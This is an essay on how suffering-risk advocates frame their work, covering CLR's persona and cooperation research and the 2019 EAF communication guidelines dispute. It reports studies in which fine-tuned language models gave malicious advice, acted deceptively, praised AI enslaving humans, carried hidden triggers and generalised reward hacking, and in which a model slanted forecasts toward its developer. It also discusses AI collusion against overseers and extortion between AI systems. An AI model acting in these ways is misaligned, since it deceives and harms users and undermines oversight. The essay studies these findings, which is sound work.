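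Pursuing a general goal such as widening moral concern may even increase s-risks, and the Center for Reducing Suffering acknowledges that it has possible downsides. For instance, people who come to value digital minds might want to create trillions of them, and some of those minds could suffer. The Center also suggests developing suffering-focused views. This goal is more targeted, but it may alienate people with other values, and the Center notes that it could lead to zero-sum contests with them.

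Ajantaival anticipates part of the objection. He says that no proxy fully matches the real aim, that there is no clear consensus on which are best, and that people should keep revising them. He also points out that a small group cannot reduce s-risks alone, and that others will join in more readily if they share the goal. These are good reasons to have some general goals. The health analogy is less convincing. Doctors know that exercise protects people because researchers have compared the health of those who exercise with that of those who don't, but nobody can make such a comparison for civilisations.

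Advocates can test a project by asking how it would change if s-risks did not matter. In that case, the researcher comparing ten countries might pick the ten largest democracies. Someone worried about s-risks would look harder at leaders who could use AI to rule without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, because such leaders might later be impossible to remove. If the project would not change, it may still be worth doing, but the advocate should be wary of raising money for it as s-risk work.

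### Encouragement and the truth

Many advocates in other fields insist on ending with something readers can do. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* warns that people who hear "no source of hope" will feel hopeless, and suggests telling them about government testing and encouraging them to write to their representatives. *Risky Business*, an appeal from the nuclear-risk organisation NTI, goes further: "We cannot describe problems without offering pathways for action." This is dangerous as a strict rule for writing about s-risks, because a writer who has no well-supported pathway will be tempted to invent one.

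Health messages can assure readers that they are able to do what the message recommends, and that doing it will help. Advocates for s-risks should keep these two assurances apart. A nurse can usually give both, but an advocate can truthfully tell a philosophy student only that she is able to work on the problem, not that her work will make any difference. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted a message as reassuring if it contained either assurance, so their findings don't show whether the first is enough on its own.

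Ajantaival has two replies to the worry that nobody knows what works. Following Vinding, he argues that people can identify good strategies without being able to predict outcomes, as they do in games, business and politics. This is true, but chess players learn which strategies are good by losing games, and humanity can't replay its future. He also draws on DiGiovanni's suggestion that people could try to avoid foreseeable conditions that would lock in large-scale suffering, and leave their successors with more knowledge and resources. This is easier to defend because it depends only on the claims that some mistakes would be hard to undo and that later people may know more. It gives readers a reason to start without telling them that they will succeed.

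Ajantaival warns against acting too early, because increasing s-risks could be the worst thing a person ever does. Advocates should not hide this warning when they encourage readers, but it applies much more to lobbying a government than to reading a book.

### A despairing paragraph rewritten

Suppose an advocate has written this for a student magazine:

> Companies will build programs that can suffer and treat them the way we treat chickens. A handful of researchers are writing papers about it that no government will read. By the time anyone proves that a program can feel pain, there will be trillions of them. You can care about this if you like, but it won't change anything.

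An editor asks for something more hopeful, and the advocate adds a new ending:

But it doesn't have to be this way. Each of us can help build a future free from suffering by choosing compassion and cooperation, including in our conversations.

The new ending names two of Ajantaival's positive goals, but a student who agrees with every word still has nothing to do on Monday. "Every conversation counts" is also false, since some conversations put people off. The paragraph needs a smaller promise and a more definite request:

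> Companies may one day build programs that can suffer, and treat them the way we treat chickens. Few people are working on this, and they don't yet know what would prevent it and may not find out in time. If you want to see whether you could help, you could start with Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, which is free and about a hundred pages long. You could then choose one claim in it that you doubt, write two pages on why, and show them to someone who will argue with you. This probably won't change the future, but it will give you a much better idea of whether you want to work on this problem.

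This version keeps the bad news but drops the predictions that nobody could support. A student can finish the suggested reading in a couple of weekends and will learn something from it even if Baumann turns out to be wrong about s-risks. This version includes no claim that the reading will reduce those risks.

Most readers of the magazine will not write two pages, so the advocate may want to offer them another real step, such as donating to a campaign against battery cages. The donation might slightly widen people's concern for other minds, but the advocate should say that the money will mainly help hens.

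## Presenting the work as worst-case AI safety or as cooperation research

Unlike Baumann's book, technical papers by s-risk researchers seldom mention suffering. The researchers mostly publish these papers as AI safety, sometimes "worst-case" AI safety, or as research on cooperation between AI systems. These labels attract collaborators because many other people want the same problems solved, but they also make it harder to see why s-risk researchers chose these problems over others.

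### From "suffering-focused" to "worst-case"

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, began with how much has to go right for advanced AI to bring about a flourishing future. The right group has to build the first superintelligent system, find out how to give it good values, describe those values adequately and avoid many errors that are hard to foresee. Gloor hoped that other researchers would manage all this, but he wanted a few people to prepare for their failure. He called a measure "fail-safe" if it would reduce the suffering caused by an out-of-control AI.

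One fail-safe measure is a backup goal, a simpler and less ambitious goal that takes over if the main one fails safety tests. Gloor thought such measures would look good, or at worst "unobjectionable", to people with almost any values. That seems right for a backup that takes over only after something has clearly gone wrong. But he noted that people with different values would have to agree on the tests, and an example with invented numbers shows why they might not.

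Suppose an AI shows a warning sign, and there is now a 95 per cent chance of a good future, worth 100, and a 5 per cent chance of an s-risk, worth −100*w*, where *w* is again the extra weight a person gives to suffering. The backup would lead to an empty future worth 0. Continuing with the main goal has an expected value of 95 − 5*w*, which is 90 at *w* = 1 and −5 at *w* = 20. An engineer with *w* = 1 would let the AI continue and one with *w* = 20 would trigger the backup, although they agree about all the probabilities.

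Gloor's values also led him to questions that other safety researchers had little reason to ask. He compared a superintelligent AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible with one whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip. Either might wipe out humanity. But the first would use nearly all its resources to make paperclips, while the second could devote whole galaxies to machinery and simulations that help it protect its paperclip, some of which might contain suffering minds. He therefore suggested steering AI development away from the second kind. He also recommended work outside engineering, such as spreading suffering-focused ethics and concern for unfamiliar kinds of mind.

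In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Baumann (2018) used a more neutral name for the idea but was open about its purpose. He defined worst-case AI safety as AI safety "focused on s-risk reduction", and called the choice between this work and alignment "mainly a normative question" about how preventing severe suffering compares with achieving a utopian future. He excluded moral advocacy and international cooperation from the term, though he wasn't sure that technical work was more valuable.

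The work still included digital minds. In a companion post, *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, Baumann suggested training neural networks to recognise suffering, and mentioned a Cambridge system that assesses pain in sheep. He also suggested tripwires, in which researchers would give an AI an apparent chance to gain a lot by causing vast suffering, and a hidden mechanism would shut it down if it took it.

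People who see the phrase "worst-case" without Baumann's definition will probably take it to mean human extinction. In 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk says on its *Research* page that it aims to address "worst-case risks" from advanced AI, without specifying there which cases are worst. It does name s-risks in the first sentence of a short description elsewhere on its website.

One commenter on Baumann's introduction doubted that s-risks needed separate technical research. The commenter argued that good alignment methods might serve very different goals, just as Google uses the same algorithms to answer very different searches. Gloor replied that the worst outcomes might come from AI that developers had almost aligned, and that general progress on alignment would not necessarily prevent those outcomes. Baumann was less sure, because a completely misaligned AI could also cause incidental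 suffering or fight other systems. In 2017, Sotala and Gloor had suggested that some general safety work also prevents s-risks and that some safeguards may be specific to them.

In the same reply, Gloor said that most of his 2016 proposals now seemed "inapplicable" and too clumsy compared with the best alignment methods. He preferred research on bargaining and threats. S-risk researchers therefore had a technical reason to move towards cooperation research, regardless of what they thought of the name.

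### Choosing research that outsiders recognise

In 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) still introduced its empirical agenda with s-risks and the deliberate creation of suffering during conflicts between AI systems. Its *2025 Plans* set a different priority, under which most of its research effort would go into an "externally legible empirical agenda" using language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. CLR expected many promising ways of reducing s-risks to depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and other safety researchers. By the end of 2025 it wanted these groups to recognise it as a leader in one area of research.

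CLR considered three areas: how models acquire different characters, how they behave in long negotiations with each other, and how AI assistants could help with research on strategy. It said it would choose based on tractability, fit with the team and opportunities for outside collaboration. CLR named collaboration as a criterion before choosing, which is good evidence that the wish for partners affected the work itself as well as its description. Relevance to s-risks mattered too, since CLR gave an s-risk reason for two of the areas and expected the third to speed up its existing research.

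The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) chose to study characters, or "personas". Its 2026 *Model Persona Research Agenda* gives a reason unrelated to reputation. Nobody has access to the future systems that might cause s-risks, and no single route to catastrophe stands out, so CLR wanted research that would be useful in many scenarios. This reason and the reputational one may both be true. They also favour similar projects, because a finding that applies to many scenarios is likely to interest many people.

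### How a narrow bad habit can spread

In this research, a persona is a bundle of traits that tend to occur together. Language models learn from human text, and a character in that text who secretly cheats customers is probably more likely than most to be unpleasant in other ways. If developers train a model to show one of these traits, it may begin to show the others.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), gave language models further training on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. According to the abstract on CLR's list, the models then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and produced statements that AI should enslave humans, all in conversations unrelated to code. The team called this "emergent misalignment".

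The researchers also tested whether insecure code alone was responsible. Models did not become malicious when they were trained on examples in which the user asked for such code for a computer security class. This fits the persona explanation, since a teacher who demonstrates a security hole has a different character from a programmer who hides one. In another experiment, models misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the conversation, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed the problem.

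The effect was inconsistent, and the same model sometimes behaved well. In a later article in *Nature*, the researchers reported misaligned answers in as many as 50 per cent of cases. Other experiments showed that the training examples need not be harmful. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on over a thousand examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. The tasks were harmless, such as writing poems, but one model went on to write fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Woodruff (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes in music and architecture, and it then gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time.

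CLR cares about these results because they show malice arising by accident. An indifferent AI might kill people for their resources, but a sadistic or spiteful one might keep its victims alive. CLR argues that this could be much worse than the destruction of everything valuable, and considers malicious personas more relevant to s-risks than other AI safety topics.

The experiments support only the first part of this argument. A chatbot can praise slavery without having any goals, and nobody knows whether such traits would survive the training of a far more capable system. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* acknowledges that future AI may have characters unlike any human's, or that intense training may produce certain traits regardless of the persona a model starts with. The center calls the research a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's.

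AI companies took up the problem for their own reasons. OpenAI's researchers found patterns of activity inside affected models that were linked to toxic characters, and they could change how often the models misbehaved by strengthening or weakening those patterns. Anthropic studied a remedy called inoculation prompting, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also led a paper on it. Researchers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction when people use the model. Because the instruction accounts for the bad behaviour, training is less likely to change the model's general character. CLR reports that Anthropic found the method effective against reward hacking and the emergent misalignment that follows from it.

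People don't need suffering-focused values to want these problems solved. For example, no company wants its AI to recommend poisoning husbands. But people may need such values to prioritize preventing malice over fixing other faults in AI. Someone mainly worried about extinction could agree that malice is dangerous but spend the same money on preventing AI from pursuing apparently harmless goals with no regard for people, if that seemed more likely to cause extinction.

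The persona agenda also covers less than Gloor's original idea. CLR says it is mainly concerned with AI that creates suffering deliberately. This focus leaves out the digital workers whose owners don't care about them, as well as efforts to persuade those owners to care. It would be unfair to blame the label for this, because CLR had already argued that some risks of deliberate harm were among the largest s-risks in expectation. But someone who learned about s-risks only through the persona papers would not learn that indifference alone might cause them.

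Some of the published work has only a loose connection with s-risks. In 2026 Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, including a CLR researcher, tested whether models' own values affect the information they give. Claude Opus 4.8 rated a collapse of the AI boom as less likely when a user was considering investing in Anthropic, its developer, than when the user was considering OpenAI. This matters to investors, and hidden values could matter a great deal in a more powerful system. But the experiment would probably look the same if nobody had ever thought about s-risks.

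CLR's unpublished work on spite passes that test more easily. It examines whether models become spiteful after training on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always another's loss. Many safety researchers might study how competition affects AI, but someone worried about s-risks has a special reason to look for a willingness to accept a loss in order to hurt others.

### One experiment, two abstracts

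CLR adapts its explanations to its readers. The persona agenda on its website begins with astronomical suffering. The LessWrong version begins with the problem of making AI behave well in unfamiliar situations and gives the argument about sadism later. Its summary says that preventing malicious personas probably reduces "both x-risk and s-risk".

The abstract of the emergent misalignment paper doesn't mention suffering. It presents a surprising result, the experiments that narrow down its cause, and the lack of a full explanation.

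CLR's spite project has no public abstract, so the following two are invented. A machine-learning conference might receive this one:

> We study whether training on constant-sum games makes language models spiteful in other settings. We train models on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, then test them on games in which both players can gain. We measure how often a model gives up part of its own payoff to reduce the other player's.

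And a workshop on s-risks might receive this one:

> An AI system that wanted others to suffer could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. We study one way such a motive might arise. Competitive games may teach a model to value other players' losses for their own sake, and a powerful system with this trait might carry out threats even when it gained nothing. We train language models on such games and test whether they accept losses to harm others in other settings.

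Both versions report the same experiment. A reviewer can check everything in the conference version against the data. The workshop version also relies on two inferences that the experiment can't test: that paying to reduce someone's score shows a desire for them to suffer, and that results from today's models apply to a system with great power. A reviewer could reasonably ask the researchers to remove both claims from the abstract.

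But the workshop version explains why anyone would measure spite in particular, which could affect what other researchers do next. Those who read the conference version might study spiteful bidding in online auctions, while those who read the workshop version would be more likely to test whether a model still pays to harm others when the harm is extreme or when the model has already won. A sentence about s-risks in the paper's introduction could encourage such tests without overstating the results. If the paper had outside collaborators, the sentence would have to make clear whose motive it was, since the others might not share it.

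### How conflict could cause vast suffering

Presenting the work as cooperation research draws attention to a different danger. Suppose one AI system acts for people who care about digital minds, and a second wants half of the first one's computing power. The second system threatens to run a million programs in agony unless it gets its way. The threat is useful because the other side cares about that suffering, even if the system making the threat has no interest in it.

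The first system may refuse, perhaps because it has committed never to give in to threats or because it thinks the other is bluffing. If the second has committed to carrying out its threat, a million minds suffer, although neither side wanted that. AIs with the resources of many star systems could make such threats on an astronomical scale.

In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk argued that making AI systems more cooperative was one of the most promising ways to prevent deliberate harm of this kind. It also called this "robustly valuable for everybody" who wants to shape the long-run future, and pointed to two research agendas with other motives. One good reason to agree, noted by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, is that AI systems can obey their owners perfectly and still fight if the owners' interests conflict.

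Better cooperation between AI systems may not benefit everybody, however. Hammond and colleagues count collusion as a danger in its own right, because AI systems might cooperate against customers or the people overseeing them. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that the ability to keep a promise can also make a threat credible, and that understanding other agents helps a system deceive them. It therefore wants to support work that improves cooperation more than it improves these harmful abilities. S-risk researchers have particular reason to care about this distinction, because more credible threats might be what they fear.

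### From an s-risk agenda to a foundation

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, now a Center on Long-Term Risk research agenda, was the Effective Altruism Foundation's in late 2019 and early 2020. Its summary describes research on avoiding conflict between AI systems, drawing on game theory, international relations and machine learning, and doesn't mention s-risks. The separate preface does, and explains how threats could lead to them. At about the same time, the foundation listed the agenda in its plans for 2020 directly below its mission of reducing s-risks. Readers of the preface or the plans would have known the motive, but someone who followed a link to the summary might not have.

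In May 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation, which works on the agenda's subject, announced a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the funder committed the money partly on CLR's advice, and three CLR staff formed the team that set up the new foundation. Ruairi Donnelly, who chaired CLR's board, was also a prospective trustee. CLR depended heavily on the same funder and said it might struggle to continue at its current level without that support.

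The Swiss funder also gave $3 million to a new laboratory for cooperative AI at Carnegie Mellon University. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave the laboratory another $500,000 as its first major grant, according to the foundation's *Announcements* page. The funder took the name Polaris Ventures in 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. Jesse Clifton, who led CLR until January 2025, is a grantmaker there and a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, was a CLR research fellow in 2021.

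These links show that people concerned about s-risks did much to create the foundation, but not that it is an s-risk organisation under another name. Its other trustees include Microsoft's chief scientific officer and Taiwan's first digital minister, and its advisers include researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. AISafety.info's *What is the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s research agenda?* describes the foundation as sharing staff with CLR but not formally affiliated with it, and as having a wider focus than s-risks.

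The Cooperative AI Foundation's public materials reflect that wider focus. Its mission page describes its aim as improving the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI for the benefit of all, and doesn't mention s-risks. Its early website didn't mention them either, but carried a statement from its funder about wanting to improve "the quality of life of future generations". In June 2026, the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* invited proposals on the safety of large groups of AI agents, again without mentioning s-risks. One of the call's four research areas covers systems for identity, reputation and commitment, but none of the descriptions mentions threats or extortion.

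The label has therefore changed which work gets done. It has brought money and academic jobs to little-studied questions about threats. The foundation has funded a project at Uppsala University on measuring how well AI systems can coerce others, and it supported CLR's research on spite. But the label also covers problems with little connection to s-risks. In one experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two models, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones, had to make way for emergency vehicles. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

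Hammond and colleagues expect more capable AI to solve many problems in which all the systems want the same outcome, such as letting ambulances through, whereas greater capability may worsen conflicts between systems with different aims. A funder trying to reduce s-risks would therefore put most of the money into work on conflict, but one whose goal is simply "better cooperation" has less reason to do so.

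Digital minds have largely become a separate subject, though research on them continues. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI dangers, lists the welfare of AI systems and the risks from groups of AI agents in adjacent but separate categories. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* also lists AI welfare and conflict as separate interests of the funder, which has supported a university programme on the ethics of other minds. Researchers who study bargaining may therefore never meet those who study whether the things AI systems bargain over can suffer.

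### Safe Pareto improvements

CLR's current work on cooperation includes research on safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes these as ways of changing how AI systems bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. The idea grew out of Caspar Oesterheld's unpublished work at CLR in 2016. He later developed it formally with Vincent Conitzer, who leads the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon.

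One version is a simulated war. Suppose two systems are competing for resources worth 100, and each commits itself to demanding 60 before it can see that the other has done the same. Suppose also that a real war would destroy 80 and leave the winner with the remaining 20. With equal chances of winning, each system could expect 10 on average. If they had agreed beforehand to simulate the war and accept its result, the winner would take all 100 and each could expect 50, without either having to lower its demand or agree on what would be fair.

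The designers of the system that cares about digital minds could instead give it a surrogate goal, making it care slightly more about something harmless, such as whether anyone displays a certain pattern on a screen. An extortionist would then do best to threaten to display the pattern. The system would concede as much as before, but nobody would suffer if the threat were carried out.

Both methods could go wrong, because a system that expects to lose less if negotiation fails may demand 80 instead of 60. That would make real war more likely with any opponent that hadn't accepted the arrangement. DiGiovanni therefore studies how each side could show that its demands are no higher than they would be without the arrangement. He acknowledges that advanced AI may well discover such methods itself, but it might first make commitments that rule them out.

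The simulated war could also cause suffering itself, which someone thinking only about bargaining could easily miss. If the simulation is detailed enough to contain soldiers and civilians with minds, the systems have replaced one war full of suffering with another. Gloor worried in 2016 that AI might run simulations containing sentient beings. A simple calculation of who would win avoids the problem, but engineers have no reason to insist on one unless they have heard of digital minds.

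CLR presents this research at several levels of abstraction. One conference paper by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé opens with players who fail to coordinate in a game such as Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Their LessWrong post on the same work opens with failed negotiations that could lead to wars between great powers or sudden wars between AI systems. Neither opening mentions s-risks. For AI companies, DiGiovanni plans a "pitch" that will explain the methods, give historical precedents such as single combat, show mistakes by current models and suggest low-effort ways to keep the option open. His list doesn't include s-risks either.

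### An accurate description or a missing reason?

One can defend both labels as plain descriptions of the work. Emergent misalignment would be just as surprising if none of its discoverers had heard of s-risks, and a proof about bargaining is valid regardless of its author's motive. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had their own reasons to study or fund these subjects. Scientists seldom explain in an abstract why they chose their field, and readers seldom need to know. CLR also states its motive on its website, where a curious reader can quickly find it.

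A critic could reply that readers need to know something about the researchers' motive to understand their priorities. A policy adviser who reads ten papers on malicious AI and none on indifferent AI may conclude that experts consider malice the more likely danger. But the researchers may think malice is less likely and so much worse that it deserves more attention, which depends partly on how they weigh suffering against other losses. The adviser would then have mistaken a moral judgement for a forecast, even though every paper was accurate.

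The criticism has more force when researchers ask for something that other projects also need. If keeping safe Pareto improvements available requires almost nothing of an AI company, its engineers can agree to it without discussing ethics, since hardly anyone wants a catastrophic war. DiGiovanni says he does not want the pitch to push for expensive changes. But suppose the company has one engineer free for a month, who could work either on this or on making its models less useful to someone building a biological weapon. To choose, she would need to know how likely the conflict is, what CLR thinks would happen in it, and how much of the case for preventing it depends on the suffering it might cause.

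## Telling restraint from concealment

Nobody could reasonably expect CLR to explain its whole moral outlook in every request to an AI company. Most omissions are harmless, and an introduction that left nothing out would be unreadable. But an engineer deciding how to use a single month, or a donor deciding where to make a single donation, may need some of what the advocates left out.

Leaving out a fact conceals it when the audience would decide differently if they knew it, have a fair claim to know it, and can't easily find it out. Each condition excludes some innocent omissions. A few donors might stop giving to a charity if they learned that its director was getting divorced, but they have no fair claim to know. Passengers have a fair claim to know a ticket's refund rules, but a rail company doesn't conceal the rules by leaving them off its posters, because passengers can easily look them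 up. Museum visitors can't easily find out who supplies the light bulbs, but the answer would change hardly anyone's decision to visit.

The fair claim is the hardest condition to judge. In *The Intent to Deceive*, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan (1977) argued that a person can deceive by omission, such as by deliberately letting someone go on believing something false. By that standard alone, a speaker on s-risks might be deceiving a listener whenever she chose not to correct his mistake about her ethics. In *Lying and Deception*, Thomas Carson (2010) argued that withholding information can be deception if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. His example is a tax adviser who doesn't mention an exemption that would save the client a lot of money. A stranger on a train who kept quiet about the same exemption would not be deceiving anyone.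 Advocates' obligations usually fall between these two cases, and are closer to the adviser's when they ask people for money or work.

Concealment is not always wrong. People were right to hide refugees from murderous governments. Utilitarians have a special difficulty because they judge secrecy only by its results. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick argued that it may be right to do and privately recommend what it would be wrong to advocate openly, and to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. He added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet too. Bernard Williams derided the idea as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because an enlightened few would decide what everyone else should believe.

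In *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick, arguing that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to accept that an act may sometimes be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly. That is hard to deny, but it gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious of consequentialists. If a donor believes that an organisation's staff would keep any secret that seemed likely to do good, she can infer very little about their views from their silence on a subject. Organisations that employ many consequentialists therefore have more to gain than most from publishing their rules about what they leave out.

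### Nine months of private guidelines

EAF's 2019 advice on discussing pessimism partly resembled Sidgwick's. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) suggested circulating risky material privately among researchers, and reported that EAF had successfully raised awareness of s-risks this way. EAF also kept the advice private at first, asking readers to check with Stefan Torges, one of its two executive directors, before sharing it. Beckstead likewise wrote that the companion guidelines were "not intended for publication", and asked readers to request permission before sharing them.

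EAF wrote its first version in March 2019, and Beckstead's text is dated 3 July. That month, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1 million over two years to EAF. Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators. On 18 July Torges sent both documents to Simon Knutsson, who was by then a doctoral student in Stockholm but still appeared on FRI's website. Knutsson objected to the whole arrangement and on 29 July proposed that FRI remove him from the site. He published his criticisms on 16 October. In December EAF published both documents with its plans for 2020.

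In the message that came with the documents, quoted in Knutsson (2019), Torges called them a "coordinated effort" and acknowledged that "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". He expected public discussion to improve anyway, because more widely read authors would take EAF's concerns into account. EAF had already commented on important articles by 80,000 Hours and on Toby Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. Torges was confident that both sides would gain.

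It is odd that he included s-risks, since the guidelines encouraged people to write about practical ways of reducing them. He may only have meant that fewer texts would dwell on how bad the future could be. But some of EAF's donors may have given money specifically to make s-risks better known. Those donors would have wanted to know about this change and had a fair claim to, but they had no easy way of finding out until the autumn.

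### Knutsson's charges

Knutsson's most serious charge is about money. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written guidelines. He also says EAF told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them.

Both organisations publicly connected funding with communication. On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that EAF's speculative, suffering-focused work "needs to be communicated about carefully, and could be counterproductive otherwise", and that it had previously felt ambivalent about EAF's work. In its plans for 2020, EAF said it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and named this grant as an example. These statements make Knutsson's account of the conversation plausible, but they don't show that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines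 a condition, because EAF could have adopted them in the hope of pleasing a funder who never asked for them.

In the autumn Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant was explicitly or implicitly conditional on the guidelines, and whether anyone had told EAF that writing them would make a grant larger or more likely. According to Knutsson, a communications officer replied that there was nothing to add beyond the grant page, which he thought did not answer him. He also asked Torges whether Beckstead had edited EAF's document or wanted it to recommend his own dissertation. Knutsson (2019) reports that Torges first said he couldn't share more information, and then that EAF wasn't interested in discussing it with him. These refusals left the public unable to rule out a secret bargain, but they aren't evidence of one, because organisations decline to answer hostile critics for many reasons.

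EAF's documents partly answer the question about Beckstead. In its plans for 2020, EAF said it had worked with him to develop the guidelines. EAF's own text includes a footnote in which he works through examples of violence that the community would not tolerate, but the same examples appear in his document, so EAF may have copied them from there. None of this shows that he shaped the advice about pessimism. That claim also rests on what Knutsson gathered from a conversation.

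The reading list troubled Knutsson too. For moral questions, EAF's guidelines suggested works by seven authors. One of them, Beckstead, had written the companion document, and four others (Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman) had endorsed it. Knutsson suspects that people were using money and connections to promote their own ideas. A more innocent explanation is that these were among the best-known writers on the subject in effective altruism, and any list of opposing views would have included several of them.

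Knutsson also objected on grounds of academic freedom. EAF wanted people to follow the guidelines in scholarly publications and sent them to university employees it did not fund. He argued that this went against the scientific ideal of letting ideas compete. He was apparently not the only academic with doubts. When Torges asked if he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson felt unable to endorse the guidelines as an academic, Torges compared this to the reservations of GPI, the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. GPI is not on Beckstead's list of endorsers. No one forbade Knutsson to write anything, but a doctoral student who will soon need a grant may feel pressure to comply even without a prohibition.

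Knutsson also objected to three approaches that EAF's directors made to authors:

- On 26 July, Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on the world destruction argument, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the subject.
- Torges contacted the philosophy professor whose seminar abstract had argued that someone could reasonably believe extinction would be good overall. Knutsson doesn't know what Torges said.
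- Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other executive director, spoke to someone who was about to post a question about utilitarianism on the Effective Altruism Forum. He told Knutsson he might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. The post went up on 6 September and quoted Knutsson's paper.

There is no evidence that any of these authors changed or withdrew a text. Philosophers often comment on each other's drafts, and Knutsson says he would normally have no objection. It bothered him that the suggestion came from people who had just reached an understanding with a funder's representative. A writer needs to know about such an interest to judge the advice. Knutsson knew about it, but it isn't clear whether the professor did.

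Knutsson's case is weakest on motives. He doubts that fear of violence fully explains the guidelines, because some of the philosophers who endorsed them have promoted moral theories that also seem to permit killing when the results are good enough. He suspects they wanted to suppress rival views. That is possible, but people can sincerely fear violence and also welcome hearing less from their opponents. Knutsson himself attributed no malice to EAF's staff and said he lacked conclusive evidence for some of his points.

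Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum were mostly unimpressed by *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*. One commenter called it "very reasonable" to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world, and criticised Knutsson for barely trying to verify his claims and for not giving the people he accused a chance to reply. Knutsson had explained that he was short of time, feared for his safety and did not expect honest answers. Another commenter would have welcomed a better-researched essay a third as long. Much of this criticism is fair, particularly of the digressions about one philosopher's CV and another's ghostwriter. But it applies less to the passages about the guidelines, because those rely partly on documents that EAF later published.

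### Was the private advice concealment?

EAF argued in its defence that it had a responsibility to the people who came to s-risks through its writings. It wanted them to share its cooperative approach and rejection of violence. It had always meant to describe the effort in its end-of-year update, and it published the full documents after some community members asked for transparency. In its list of the year's mistakes, it conceded that it would have been worth publishing them sooner.

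EAF's concession seems right. For example, a scholar might read a new article about s-risks in which an EAF-funded researcher describes several ways to prevent conflict between AI systems without asking whether the future will be good overall. The scholar might conclude that the researcher has no strong opinion on that question. She would be less likely to conclude this if she knew that EAF discouraged people from raising it.

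She would have a fair claim to know about the guidelines if following them was a condition of the author's funding, as Knutsson understood it to be. Academic readers generally expect authors to disclose such conditions. Before October 2019, she could have found out only if someone showed her a private document, so on Knutsson's understanding, EAF's policy did conceal something from her. If the guidelines were only advice, her claim is weaker, because authors don't normally list all the advice they have accepted.

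Sidgwick's argument does little to excuse keeping the policy private. EAF feared that an essay on how bad the future could be might inspire a reader to violence. That is a reason to withhold the essay, but not the policy, which condemns violence at length. A policy of restraint also works well when everyone knows about it, just as doctors can decline to discuss their patients without pretending to have none.

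Beckstead had already suggested a remedy in a footnote. Where following the guidelines seemed to conflict with promoting the truth, he advised writers to explain why they had gone out of their way to include certain subjects. Writers could do the same for subjects they left out. An acknowledgement might read: "My funder encourages researchers to write about practical measures and not about whether the future will be bad overall. I have followed that advice here." The scholar would then know how to interpret the author's silence, and the acknowledgement would not lead anyone to think about extinction as a solution.

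### How the organisations describe their values

The guidelines were private for nine months. Many more people see what the organisations say about their values on their websites and in their appeals.

In the earlier mission statement, *Our Mission*, Gloor wrote directly that FRI studied how best to "reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future". The name "Foundational Research Institute" didn't mention suffering, so leaving the word out of the new name in 2020 wasn't necessarily a retreat.

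The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) gave several reasons for the change besides the ones about grandiosity and academics' associations with "suffering". British law protects the word "institute". People could easily confuse EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism, especially after EAF moved to London. The group also now made grants, ran workshops and gave career advice as well as publishing research. Staff and community members began with more than 600 ideas and wanted a name that was respectable, easy to understand and flexible enough for future plans. They thought "risk" would still convey, to some degree, that they were trying to prevent bad outcomes.

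The new name was restraint rather than concealment by this test. Many people who hear "long-term risk" will probably think of extinction, but an academic who agrees to a meeting with that impression can read the mission statement before agreeing to anything else. The first reason given in the announcement for the change also mentioned risks of astronomical suffering.

The organisations' appeals and introductions have varied more than their names.

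| | Stated aim | What it tells people about moral views | Advice for people who disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAF's advice to donors, 2019 | Reducing s-risks | Belief in some form of suffering-focused ethics is one reason to give | Give to a donor lottery or to EA Funds instead |
| CLR's appeal, 2022 | Reducing the worst s-risks | Suffering-focused ethics combined with longtermism is the first reason to give | Other reasons to support CLR, such as its work on AI conflict |
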